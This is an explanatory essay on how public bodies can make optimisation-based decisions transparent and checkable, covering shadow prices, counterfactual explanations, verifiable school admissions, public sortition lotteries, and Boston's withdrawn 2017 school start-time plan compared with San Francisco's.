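Most parents would learn little from "C(x) ≤ 12", but they would understand that a higher cap could spare 300 children. The table also shows that raising the cap from $11 million to $12 million changes nothing, so campaigning for that increase would be pointless. Similarly, if the town limited bus rides to an hour and dropping the limit made no difference, residents would have little reason to fight over it.

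The council would have to word this carefully. Raising the cap by $1 million would increase spending by $2 million, because B leaves $1 million of the cap unspent.

The council also couldn't simply copy the figure from its software. Shadow prices come from linear programming, where amounts can vary smoothly, and *Strong duality and sensitivity analysis in semi-infinite linear programming* (2015) describes them in that setting as the marginal value of each resource. School timetables change in jumps, so raising the cap from $12 million to $12.9 million gains nothing, but the next $100,000 spares 300 children. Solvers report similar-looking figures for problems with yes-or-no decisions, but *An exact solution method for binary equilibrium problems with compensation* (2015) warns that these can't be read as the gain from loosening a constraint. Many electricity markets set prices with them anyway,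 but the council would do better to rerun the search with several caps and publish the results.

Britain's health service offers a real example, although officials there appraise treatments one at a time and don't run a search. NICE (2026), the body that recommends treatments, announced in April that its usual limit had risen from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per quality-adjusted life year, a unit that combines length and quality of life. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* argues that with a fixed budget the limit should equal the "health shadow price", which reflects the best alternative use of the money. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that the health service can produce one such year for about £13,000. If so, funding a medicine that costs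 £26,000 per quality-adjusted year takes two such years from other patients for each one it provides.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues opposed the increase in an editorial. The government defends the increase as a way to get patients new medicines faster. NICE accepts that any recommendation takes funds from other care, and considers it right for an elected government to set overall spending. Whichever side is right, a patient who knew only the published limit could not tell how much care it displaces.

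### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

Officials reluctant to publish a formula can object that people will game it by changing their behaviour or their data to get a better result. A head teacher who knew that the search counts late children might exaggerate her enrolment to make a late slot for her school look worse. But the council can check enrolment against its own records, and nobody can easily fake the distance between two schools. Kidney exchanges face a harder version of this problem, since a hospital may gain by keeping its easily matched patients out of the shared pool. Chang and colleagues note that economists have worked on rules that give hospitals an incentive to report all their patients. Keeping the formula secret is a weaker protection, because well-connected people may learn it anyway.

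The objective and the cap identify nobody, so privacy is a weaker reason to withhold them than to withhold a list of home addresses and bus stops, which would identify children. When Boston's school district invited outsiders to work on its bus routes, it released 22,420 simulated student addresses instead of real ones. Researchers can test a routing method on simulated addresses, but they can't use them to check the plan for the real students. For that check, the council would need to give an independent auditor confidential access to the real data.

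A vendor may also claim that its software is a trade secret. Viens and colleagues observe that the two best-known commercial solvers generate alternative solutions by undisclosed methods. But a council can publish its goals, limits and data without revealing how the solver searches. Anyone could then add up the cost and late children for B without running a search, and a critic who found a better timetable could prove it the same way. Guan and colleagues avoided the problem by building their model on a free, open-source solver and releasing it publicly. A council that has already signed a contract may have less freedom to publish, which is a good reason to settle the terms before buying.

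### What an outsider needs to reproduce the choice

Researchers often leave out basic details even when writing for other specialists. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a review of studies that use optimisation to plan energy systems, found that 14% of 308 studies did not name their modelling framework. In about 27%, reviewers could not establish the time steps. The British guide to weighting also leaves out a needed explanation. It shows how option C can overtake option A after a modest change in weights, but C's score on one criterion changes from 40 in an early table to 80 in later ones without explanation. If the score had stayed at 40, A would have won both times.

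Councils also need to publish the model they used. In 2021 Boston used a simplified version of Bertsimas and Delarue's assignment method, so someone who ran the full method might get a different answer.

*Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) recommends checklists that cover the problems solved, the settings and how researchers tuned them, the measures of success and the computing environment. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) adds a plain-English summary and a website where people can run the model without installing it. An outsider who reproduces timetable B has confirmed that the council followed its formula, though the formula may still be a bad one. To get that far, she would need:

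- **The options:** what the search could change, and which options people ruled out beforehand.
- **The objective:** every goal with its unit and weight, and the lowest and highest values used in any normalisation.
- **The constraints:** every limit with its exact value, including any that depend on the current situation.
- **The data:** the figures the search used and their date, with definitions such as what counts as "late". If the data are private, she needs supervised access to them.
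- **The assumptions:** every simplification, such as fixed bus travel times or students who all attend their assigned school.
- **The program:** the code, the solver and its version, the settings, the starting number for any random steps, and the type of computer.
- **The stopping point:** the time limit, and how much better an undiscovered option could be. A faster computer may get further in the same six hours.
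- **The tie-break:** how the council chose among equal or nearly equal options, with a record of any lottery.
- **The result:** the timetable exactly as the search returned it, and a list of any changes that officials made by hand afterwards.

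## Can a resident learn the reason for her own outcome and check that the rules were followed?

An analyst with everything on that list could reproduce timetable B, but a mother would probably not learn from it why her daughter's school finishes at 4:15. Aydın and colleagues call for a new field, explainable optimisation, to give people like her a justification they can use. In one of their examples, a hospital that uses optimisation to schedule its operating theatres has to postpone a patient's surgery. Each of the four audiences described earlier then needs something different from the hospital.

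| Role | In the hospital | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The managers responsible for the program | Whether another anaesthetist would prevent more cancellations than another theatre |
| Operator | The scheduler who has to move patients | Which shortage forced the change, and how likely the new schedule is to overrun |
| Affected party | The patient | Why her operation moved, and what would bring it forward |
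| Oversight body | A regulator | Whether the schedule followed the priority rules and discriminated against anyone |

A report on bottlenecks would help the managers, but it wouldn't tell the patient the reason for her own outcome, and Aydın and colleagues expect her to suspect neglect or incompetence. If the only free anaesthetist went to a trauma case, they think the hospital should tell her that and explain why emergencies come first.

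As with weights and constraints, most of the evidence on explaining and checking these decisions comes from theorems, worked examples and computer experiments rather than studies of how residents react.

### Why this start time and not another?

The daughter's school, Hill School, starts at 9:30. Her mother wants to know why it can't start at 8:40 and finish at 3:25. The council can answer by giving her what she wants on paper and seeing what gets worse. An analyst adds her wish to the model as an extra constraint, leaves everything else alone and runs the search again:

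minimise L(x), subject to C(x) ≤ 12 and Hill School starts at 8:40

Hill shares its buses with Park School, across town, which they serve first under timetable B. In the new solution the two schools trade places. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the town's.)

| | Timetable B | Best timetable with Hill at 8:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Late children at Hill | 180 | 0 |
| Late children at Park | 0 | 240 |
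| Late children elsewhere | 320 | 320 |
| All late children | 500 | 560 |
| Yearly cost | $11.0 million | $11.6 million |

The council can now tell her that giving Hill the earlier slot would push Park into the late one, send 60 more children home late overall and cost another $600,000 a year. She can follow this, and dispute it, without any mathematics. She might question Park's enrolment figure. If Hill's pupils are six and Park's are sixteen, she might argue that the objective should not count them equally, because a late finish is worse for 180 small children than for 240 teenagers.

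The comparison is fair only if the analyst solves the second problem as thoroughly as the first. If the solver had six hours for the original and five minutes for the mother's version, the shorter search might account for some of the 60 extra late children. The answer can also become unwieldy, because moving one school in a real district may shift dozens of others. Aydın and colleagues describe research on a similar problem in route planners, which looks for a small set of traffic conditions that explains why a driver's route differs from the one he expected. For example, roadworks on his usual road may be enough to explain the difference.

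Sometimes the second run scores the same as the first. If Park had 180 pupils, 500 children would be late either way, and the objective would not favour either school. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) recommends explaining the choice in such ties by secondary criteria from outside the model. The council could point to the extra $600,000, which did not affect the search because both timetables were under the cap.

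### When no timetable fits

The mother may reply that neither school should finish late. The analyst adds a constraint that Park must also start at 8:40, and the solver finds no feasible timetable. This doesn't help her much, because a real model may have thousands of constraints and she can't tell which ones conflict.

It would be more useful to give her a smallest set of conflicting constraints, which can't all hold at once but become compatible if any one is dropped. The town's set is: Hill starts at 8:40, Park starts at 8:40, and the timetable costs at most $12 million. If both schools start at 8:40, they can't share buses, and the cheapest timetable that suits them both is C, at $13 million. The limits on drivers' hours and children's time on the bus aren't in the set, so she needn't argue about those. However, a model can contain several such sets, and resolving one conflict may only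 reveal another.

Kurtz and colleagues instead look for the smallest change to the figures that would make an infeasible problem solvable. In the town, that would be a $1 million increase in the cap. With either method, the mother learns that a spending decision prevents an earlier finish, and that the council could change it.

### What would have to change?

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to the outcome someone wanted. The idea comes from prediction, where a bank might tell a rejected borrower that she would have got her loan if she had earned €1,500 more a year. Kurtz and colleagues adapt it to optimisation. In one of their examples, a food supplier wants to know how far she must cut her price for the World Food Programme's model to include her product in its food basket. In another, the managers of a Dutch flood-protection area want to know what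 would have led to a higher safety level for their area.

Write q for the figures in the council's model, such as costs, enrolments and limits, and q′ for a changed version of them. The problem is then:

minimise the distance between q and q′, subject to: the best timetable under q′ is one the mother wants

Somebody also has to decide which figures may change. Kurtz and colleagues define three versions of the problem because several timetables can tie for best. The table shows all three versions for the town, assuming that only Park's enrolment of 240 may change.

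| Version | What the mother asks for | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one of the best timetables gives Hill the earlier slot | Park has 180 pupils |
| Strong | Every best timetable gives Hill the earlier slot | Park has 179 pupils |
| Relative, with a 10% allowance | Some timetable gives Hill the earlier slot with at most 550 late children | Park has 230 pupils |

With 180 pupils at Park there is a tie, and the solver might still pick timetable B. The relative version is by far the easiest to compute, because the analyst only has to find a timetable that is good enough, without proving that it is the best. Kurtz and colleagues find that, for problems in which amounts vary smoothly, computing the relative version takes about as long as solving the original problem, while the weak and strong versions appear intractable. School timetables involve yes-or-no choices instead.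 *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) studies the weak and strong versions for problems of this kind.

A mother can't reduce Park School's enrolment the way a supplier can cut her price. Aydın and colleagues warn that an explanation based on something a person can't change, such as telling a job applicant that she would have been hired if she were younger, gives her nothing to act on and may turn her against algorithms. Who seems responsible also depends on which figures the explanation allows to change. Hill's late finish looks like bad luck if only enrolments can change, but if the cap can change too, the explanation can also say that raising it by $1 million would have avoided the late finish, and the mother then knows whom to lobby. A council that publishes counterfactuals should therefore say which figures it held fixed.

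Evidence on which kind of explanation people find clearer is limited. A small user study in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* compared contrastive explanations with an earlier counterfactual method. On one test problem, people who saw the contrastive explanations gave a much higher average rating for understanding how the model worked (3.95 against 2.67). On the other problem, the gap (3.36 against 3.10) could be due to chance, given the size of the study.

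### Rules simple enough to state in advance

*A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) builds the explanation into the search for a solution, rather than adding it after the decision as contrastive and counterfactual explanations do. The method suits decisions that recur under changing conditions, such as choosing a route through traffic. The search produces two or four routes and a short decision tree for choosing among them, rather than a new best route each morning. For example, the tree might say "if the lake road is slow, take route 2, otherwise take route 1". Drivers can apply the rule themselves and know in advance what to expect.

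The drawback is that the rule will often pick a route that isn't the best one available. Goerigk and Hartisch score a rule from 0%, if it does no better than always using one fixed route, to 100%, if it always matches the best route:

score = 1 − (rule's time − best time) / (fixed route's time − best time)

They first tried this on computer-generated road grids. With enough examples to learn from, a simple rule for choosing among four routes scored only about three percentage points below an unrestricted choice among four. They then used 4,363 snapshots of real Chicago traffic taken over 46 days. On snapshots the rule had not learned from, it scored 12.1% with two routes and 17.6% with four. When it could use only the day of the week and the time of day, the scores fell to 1.8% and 2.7%.

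Goerigk and Hartisch conclude that interpretable rules worsen results by only a few percentage points. That holds for the artificial grids, whose traffic they generated from five patterns. In Chicago, the rules achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Goerigk and Hartisch did not test an unrestricted choice there, so some of the shortfall may come from having so few routes. The rules that people would find most natural, such as "before 7 a.m.", were the least useful. Traffic is volatile, so the method may work better on steadier problems.

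A school timetable is closer to a one-off decision, but a council can still accept a somewhat worse plan because it is simpler. Aydın and colleagues suggest limiting drivers to a few standard shifts, or adding a penalty to the objective for plans that are hard to explain. The size of the penalty is another value judgement. They also propose measuring the explanation gap, the difference between the best plan and the closest one that people can understand and accept. If the simplest acceptable timetable sent 520 children home late instead of 500, the council could publish that difference and let residents say whether simplicity was worth it.

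But people don't always want simplicity. Kurtz and colleagues recount that staff at Netherlands Railways objected to early versions of a new schedule, introduced in 2006, because every day was more or less the same. They accepted the schedule after the railway made it more varied and explained it better, so we can't tell from this case how much the explanation mattered.

### Checking a school place against published cut-offs

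A council could give the mother a clear but false explanation. If it had published the timetable's data, someone could check the explanation for her. School admissions are harder to check, because a child's place depends on other families' preferences and scores, which a district has good reason to keep private. Many districts assign places by a fixed matching procedure rather than by searching for the best-scoring option, but families have the same trouble checking the result.

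A partial solution is to publish each school's cut-off, the lowest priority score among the children it admitted. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) explains that families can then compare their child's scores with the cut-offs to see whether she got the best school her scores allow. The invented example below lists the schools in the family's order of preference.

| School | Child's score | Cut-off |
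|---|---|---|
| North | 71 | 75 |
| East | 64 | 60 |
| West | 80 | 50 |

The child misses North's cut-off by four points but meets East's, so she should get a place at East. If the district's letter offers her West, the family can show that there has been an error without knowing anything about any other child. The check is harder when schools reserve places for particular groups, because each type of place has its own cut-off and families need a consistent rule for working out which type applies. Where admissions also depend on random numbers, as in New York, a family needs to know its child's number too.

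*Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) describes another threshold that an authority could publish for each category of recipient: the rank of the best-placed eligible person who received nothing. If that person ranks ahead of someone who received something in that category, the authority needs to explain why.

Families may doubt that the district worked out their child's place correctly, or that it used the promised procedure at all. Hakimov and Raghavan, in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, call the first the verifiability problem and the second the transparency problem. Their theory shows that a district can solve the verifiability problem either by publishing cut-offs or by asking families about one school at a time, so that they learn from experience which schools turn them down. Solving the transparency problem takes both measures together. Hakimov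 and Raghavan report strong support from a laboratory experiment, although parents choosing a real school have more at stake and may be less patient with the one-school-at-a-time procedure.

### When families would have to pool what they know

*Auditability in School Choice*, by Grigoryan and Möller, contains a proof that helps explain why cut-offs alone aren't enough. In a small version of it, three children apply to three schools with one place each. Ana's first choice is North, Ben's is South and Cleo's is East. North ranks Ben first, Cleo second and Ana last, while South ranks Ana first and Ben last. The district has promised to use deferred acceptance. Under this procedure, children apply to the schools on their lists in order, and each school provisionally holds its highest-ranked applicants but drops them if higher-ranked ones apply later. All three children want different schools,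 so each should get their first choice. Instead, the district swaps Ana and Ben, sending Ana to South and Ben to North.

Ana sees that her score is below North's cut-off and assumes that Ben wanted to go there. Ben assumes the same about Ana and South. If they talk, they will learn that each wanted the other's place, but they still can't prove that the district broke its rules. Cleo might have put North first and East second, and displaced Ana from North. Ana would then have applied to South and displaced Ben. Ben would have applied to North and displaced Cleo, who would have ended up at East. This would have produced the places they see, so Ana and Ben also need Cleo's list to check whether the district followed its rules.

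Grigoryan and Möller define an auditability index as the number of people who may have to combine what they know to expose a departure from the rules. For deferred acceptance, the index equals the number of applicants, so in the worst case exposing a departure would take every family's information. Under immediate acceptance, schools permanently fill their places in each round, starting with children who listed them first. Its index is only two, so whenever the district breaks the rules, some pair of children can prove it by combining what they know.

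A different problem with immediate acceptance is that families can do better by misstating their preferences. They can safely be honest under deferred acceptance, which may be why Boston, New York and Chicago adopted it, according to the longer *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (2023). The index also measures how much private information people must reveal to expose a departure, according to the same paper.

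The worst case may be too pessimistic about deliberate cheating. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) disregards any departure that leaves some students worse off than the promised result and none better off. Swapping Ana and Ben is such a departure, so a district that cared about its students would have no motive to do it, but could still do it by mistake.

Under deferred acceptance, a district can depart from the rules unnoticed only if the result is still stable, as Möller (2026) proves in *Transparent matching mechanisms*. Stability means, among other things, that no child is refused a place she prefers to her own while a child with lower priority gets it. Top trading cycles, a rival procedure, guarantees that no group of children could all gain by exchanging places, but a district can often violate that guarantee without anyone noticing. Boston compared the two procedures in 2005 and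 chose deferred acceptance, complaining that the behind-the-scenes trading in top trading cycles made it less transparent.

Real failures have been cruder than these. Möller recounts that in 2020 Boston wrongly rejected dozens of students from its most prestigious schools, and a tutor caught the error after noticing that a student's grades didn't match the official admissions scores. A similar error occurred in 2023, despite an external audit. In Chicago, the school board's inspector general audited more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. Some failures may have been paperwork errors, but some principals had favoured the children of staff or screened out applicants over their attendance. Accurate cut-offs might have exposed some of the favouritism, because admitting a low-scoring child lowers a school's cut-off, and a rejected family could notice.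 They would not reveal a false score or a missing document, which can only be found by checking the files.

### A lottery that people can watch

If a decision involves a random draw, a public body can let people watch the draw. Citizens' assemblies are panels of randomly chosen people who deliberate on a policy and make recommendations. Organisers send thousands of invitations, then choose a panel from the volunteers, with quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. These quotas often make equal chances impossible. If 100 of 400 volunteers are women and a panel of 40 must be half women, the average chance of selection is 20% for women and about 6.7% for men.

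Optimisation can make the chances as equal as the quotas allow. In a simple version, the algorithm gives every panel that meets the quotas a probability, and solves:

maximise the smallest πᵢ, where πᵢ is the total probability of the panels that include volunteer i

A computer then draws a panel using these probabilities. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, object that observers can't confirm that any given volunteer had a chance at all. They propose replacing the hidden draw with a public one:

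1. The organisers compute the fairest probabilities as before.
2. They round these to a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, in which a likelier panel appears more than once.
3. They publish the list without names, in a form that lets people count how many panels each volunteer is on. Someone on 67 panels has a 6.7% chance.
4. They draw the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines in front of an audience.

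The organisers of an assembly in Michigan selected it in much this way in 2020.

Rounding makes the chances slightly less fair, but Flanigan and colleagues prove that, for a panel of k people and a list of m panels, the organisers can always round so that nobody's chance changes by more than k/m. With 40 people and 1,000 panels, that limit is four percentage points, which would be a large change for someone whose chance was 6.7%. Drawing one more ball allows 10,000 panels and cuts the limit to 0.4 points. In 11 real cases from seven organisations, each with a list of 1,000 panels, the actual losses were much smaller than the limit. The best method lowered the smallest chance by at most 0.21 points, and the worst loss from two simpler methods was about 0.9 points.

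Volunteers might also lie about their characteristics to improve their chances. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) offers an algorithm that limits what they can gain by lying, and shows that a version of its guarantees still holds after the rounding. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that a short list of 1,000 panels can't preserve the randomness of a method that spreads its chances over a vast number of them. If the organisers also draw the list at random, the whole process is as random as before, but the audience sees only the final draw.

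The audience also can't tell whether the published chances are the fairest possible. If the quotas require someone under 25 and only one volunteer is that young, she is certain to be chosen. This would look the same to an onlooker as organisers putting a friend on every panel. Someone would have to check the optimisation itself to rule out favouritism.

The town's council couldn't choose its timetable with a lottery machine, since few parents would want a random choice between 500 late children and 900. But if Hill and Park had the same number of pupils and the two timetables cost the same, the council could publish both and use the machine to break the tie at a public meeting.

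## Would Boston's parents have accepted the new school start times had they understood them?

In 2017 Boston's school district used optimisation to choose start times for its 125 public schools, then withdrew them sixteen days after the School Committee had unanimously approved the policy behind them. Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, later argued that people would have thought the new times better overall if they had known what the algorithm was optimising. Nobody tested this at the time, so the evidence consists of news reports, district documents and the views of people who took part.

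### What the model optimised

Boston's schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that each bus could serve up to three schools. A 1990 policy called for schools to swap slots every five years, but Bertsimas and colleagues report that the district never enforced it. By 2017, 74% of high-school students started before 8 a.m., although research links early starts to poor health and lower achievement in teenagers. A third of elementary-school children finished after 4 p.m.

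The district began asking residents about their values in 2016 and settled on four goals. High schools should start after 8, elementary schools should finish before 4, schools with many special-education students should get better times, and money saved on buses should go to classrooms. Officials also wanted the result to be fair across groups. In simplified form, the search looked for the start times with the lowest value of:

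score = w₁ × (high-school students starting before 8) + w₂ × (elementary students finishing after 4) + w₃ × (poor times for special-education students) + w₄ × (bus costs)

Officials could set the weights, w₁ to w₄, as they liked, and the MIT team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for them. To estimate bus costs quickly, the team looked at pairs of schools and asked how easily one bus could serve both in turn.

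The district also considered two goals that are not among the four. One was to give families the times they preferred. In a district survey, parents and staff rated start times between 7:00 and 9:30 on a seven-point scale. They liked 8:00 to 8:30 best on average but disagreed widely, even within a school. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars, and the district stopped trying to optimise preferences. The other goal was to limit how far each school moved from its existing time. The team had a formula for this and explored it with the district. Many of the later protests were about how far schools' times would move.

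The plan did very well on the goals officials had chosen. It cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. The team estimated that it would also free as much as $18 million for classrooms.

### What residents could see before the vote

The consultation reached about 10,000 people through 17 community meetings and other outreach, according to the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Most of them never attended a meeting. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), which Boston Public Schools presented to the School Committee three weeks before the vote, lists 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff who answered the survey and 1,660 people who commented through the website. Officials met a little over 300 residents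 at the 17 events, and about 100 students. The presentation also gives a total of about 20,000, which the district seems to have reached by adding 10,000 views of its web pages.

The survey asked parents how they felt about each start time for their own child, not whether they would accept a 7:15 start for a five-year-old so that teenagers at another school could sleep longer.

| Information | When residents could see it |
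|---|---|
| The main goals, and the reasons for changing | Before the vote |
| The survey results, including the disagreement within schools | Before the vote |
| The fact that schools share buses, so that moving one affects others | Before the vote |
| The new start time of each school | 7 December, the day after the vote |
| The effect on each racial group | By 13 December, when the superintendent cited it |
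| Other schedules the district had considered | A few examples, later, in Bertsimas and colleagues' paper |
| A tool for exploring the trade-offs | September 2018, in a newspaper |

On 6 December the committee voted for a policy that set out the criteria all future start times should optimise. The Boston Globe's *Boston School Committee approves new start times* (2017) reported that officials would disclose the hours of individual schools the next day. The committee therefore adopted the criteria before parents could see how they would affect their children's schools.

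Citizens for Public Schools' *Statement on Boston Public Schools Start Times to Boston School Committee* (2018) complains that officials never revealed the actual changes during 18 months of engagement. In the Bay State Banner, a local newspaper, an alliance of parents and students wrote that nobody at the meetings had known the process would lead to more schools starting at 7:30 or earlier. Both accounts come from opponents, but the dates are consistent with them.

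Parents also could not have found out exactly how much money their children's early mornings would save. The district first promised savings without giving an amount, and officials at meetings in December cited $5 million to $10 million.

### Sixteen days in December

The new times would have changed the schedules of 84% of schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* reported that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. At the Mendell Elementary School, the day would have ended at 1:55 instead of 4:10. One father there, a lawyer whose wife also works, calculated that his five-year-old might spend 11 hours a day at school.

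A petition posted the night the list came out had more than 4,500 signatures by Sunday morning. It had nearly 9,000 two weeks after the list appeared, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). More than 80 people signed up to speak at the School Committee's meeting on 13 December. Michelle Wu, the city council president, asked for more openness about the trade-off between start times and transport costs. She also wanted no school's start time to change by more than an hour from one year to the next, and threatened to vote against the district's budget.

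Two days after the meeting, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, wrote to families that the policy was sound but that he would delay the final schedule until January. The district then held ten public meetings in four days, each drawing about 100 people. On 22 December Chang dropped the plan for the following school year. In his letter, which the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* prints in full, he conceded that the changes disrupted family schedules more than the district had intended. He promised a new schedule for later years, but Goodman writes that Boston soon abandoned the project. The district kept the new bus routes it had already adopted, which used about 50 fewer buses.

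### The case for Ito's claim

Ito at first sided with the protesters. He co-signed a newspaper article, published on the day Chang gave up the plan, which blamed the city's political process rather than the algorithm. The MIT team then asked to meet him, and he came to think that he had helped to stop a good plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito (2018) argues that parents who understood the plan's aims would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole. The aims he lists are more sleep for teenagers, getting young children home before dark, support for children with special needs, lower costs and greater equity.

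This claim is narrower than it appears, since a parent can think a schedule is better for the city and still fight it because it is worse for her children. Ito himself doubts that privileged families would voluntarily give up good start times to help poorer ones.

There is decent evidence that parents did not understand the main trade-off. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reports that few of them knew that starting high schools later would mean starting elementary schools earlier. They could have worked this out from the published goals, but only in several steps. Schools share buses, so some have to start early. High schools no longer could, and elementary schools that started late would finish after 4 p.m., so mainly elementary schools were left to fill the early slot. Many parents told WBUR that they supported later start times for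 high schools but couldn't see why their own school's start time had to change so much.

The same Globe report came with a simulation that let readers change the weight given to cost, parents' preferences and students' health, and see the trade-offs between them. Ito thinks it would have been extremely useful from the start. But it appeared nine months after Chang withdrew the plan, and Ito offers no evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

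The protesters may also have been unrepresentative. The MIT team showed Ito a photograph of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district. Families who liked their new times had less reason to attend an evening meeting, and WBUR found many high-school students and their parents celebrating online. So the size of the protest is poor evidence of what most families thought. The survey has a similar weakness, since fewer parents replied at schools with many disadvantaged students.

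### The case against it

Chang did explain the plan at the meeting on 13 December, and WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported that parents jeered and booed. He told them that buses cost too much and that no worthwhile change could leave most schools' start times as they were. He also said that only 10% of white elementary students started before 8, against 31% of Black students and 27% of Latino students, and that the plan would even this out. This is weak evidence against Ito's view, because Chang was responsible for the plan and explained it a week late to an angry crowd.

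The opposition of civil rights groups is much harder for Ito to explain. Three groups condemned the plan, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice and the NAACP's Boston branch. They had heard the district's equity analysis and rejected its idea of equity. In their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the groups argue that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so an equal share of early finishes would hurt them more. These parents can't leave work at 1:15 and may not be able to pay for after-school care. At one YMCA, care for two children from 3:25 until 6 already cost more than $700 a month.

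Each side had figures to support it. Goodman reports that about 54% of students in every major racial group would have started between 8 and 9, the most popular hour, up from at most 39% in any group before. The civil rights groups calculated that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would start outside that hour. Both can be true if high-school students got most of the gains. QUEST, a parents' group, read the equity analysis and concluded that families of every race would lose starts between 8 and 9, which makes sense if it was looking at younger children. Even parents who knew that the algorithm "increased equity" could have disagreed about whether to count all students together or look at five-year-olds separately.

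A better understanding might even have strengthened the opposition. Chang and committee members acknowledged that little research existed on how very early starts affect young children, so the evidence for the plan was much better for teenagers than for the children it would burden most. Parents who had thought the computer left no alternative would also have learned that officials could have used the model to limit how far each school's start time moved. Ito mentions that the team could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as school days ending at 1:30.

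High-school students, whose sleep the plan was supposed to protect, might also have objected. Citizens for Public Schools says that a youth programme surveyed about three dozen of them and all opposed the change, partly because finishing later would interfere with jobs and with collecting younger siblings. The sample was tiny and came from only one programme.

### No way to ask about one school

The Henderson School shows how little the district could explain about a particular school. It teaches disabled and other children together from kindergarten to twelfth grade, and about 42% of its 852 students had special needs. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic students, and it wanted high schools to start later. Yet the Henderson, which has high-school classes, was to move from 8:30 to 7:15. One three-year-old there needed almost two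 hours to get ready in the morning and travelled with a nurse.

Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback* describes a public meeting where officials told Henderson parents that some struggling schools had done well after moving earlier, and that early buses were more reliable. These may be good reasons, but they don't explain why the school should start at 7:15 rather than 8:30. The district could have explained that by rerunning the search with the Henderson fixed at 8:30, as in the Hill School example. Instead, its website suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and, as a last resort, a transfer to another school. WBUR noted that the options did not include going back to the computer to change one school's time.

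Goodman thinks this was one of the plan's main failings. Officials can gain authority by saying that a machine produced a result, but a family that wants flexibility or an explanation may feel rebuffed. She suggests that the district should have asked for what she calls a due process tool, which would show how changing the outcome for one person or neighbourhood affects everyone else. The district had not asked for one in its competition for bus-routing software, so the MIT team had no reason to build it.

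Goodman is more doubtful than Ito that better explanation would have won parents over. She writes that visual aids and an interactive model might have helped, but that too many families may have found the changes unacceptable however well they were explained. A plan that redistributes good start times will always produce losers who object. She thinks that if residents had worked with a trial version before the vote, they might have asked for smaller changes, even if that meant less equity. Her argument therefore supports earlier disclosure because it might have changed the schedule, whereas Ito hopes it would have won support for the same one.

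Goodman's version is more convincing. The families facing a change of two hours had problems with childcare and work that an explanation couldn't solve, and they were the ones most likely to turn up. Ito may well be right that many parents would have preferred the new schedule if asked to judge it for the city as a whole. Earlier disclosure could have let the affected families object while officials still had time to adjust the weights, but it might also have ended the plan in October instead of December.

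### San Francisco gave the tool to officials

Two members of the Boston team, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, got another chance in December 2020, when San Francisco's school district asked for help. With Zhen Lian of Yale, they describe the work in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. They begin by observing that earlier reforms had failed for political reasons despite excellent algorithms.

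Their explanation is that officials and researchers had depended too much on each other. Officials often don't know what they want until they see a schedule, and then they have to wait for the researchers to produce another. The researchers have to wait for officials to decide what was wrong with the last one. Delarue, Lian and Martin find, in a simple mathematical model of two such teams, that reducing this dependence matters more than making either team faster.

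They therefore settled for a rougher estimate of bus costs. The search could then produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works. In their small version of the San Francisco problem, Drossman and colleagues estimate bus costs simply by the largest number of students who start at the same time. Buses can make several trips, so the busiest slot determines how many the district needs. Their model also penalises moving schools away from their existing times.

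The team put a few thousand good schedules into a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the conditions they cared about and saw the best schedules that met them. According to INFORMS, they could compare transport costs, community preferences and disruption to existing routines. Delarue says the aim was to find schedules that were good enough rather than the best. By April 2021 the district had chosen the new times, which save it more than $5 million a year.

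Officials used this tool, and the paper calls the process transparent in the sense that policymakers could explore the options for themselves. Parents in San Francisco, like those in Boston, received a finished schedule. They also had less notice, because the district announced the times on 25 May for a school year that began on 16 August, while Boston had given families nine months. San Francisco's case therefore doesn't show whether residents accept an optimised schedule once they understand it.

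San Francisco may instead be an example of officials using a tool to find a schedule that upset fewer people. The district's announcement (SFUSD, 2021) covers 127 of the 133 schools. Of these, 48 kept their start times and only 15 (12%) moved by an hour or more, whereas 18% of Boston's schools would have moved by at least two hours.

### What San Francisco's survey measured

Delarue, Lian and Martin cite a 2022 survey of approximately 27,000 parents and staff as evidence that their approach worked. INFORMS reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 elementary-school families and staff approved of the changes. However, Patel's *Surprise?*, a Georgia Tech student poster that analyses the survey, counts only 6,304 responses, of which 5,773 included an answer to the question about satisfaction.

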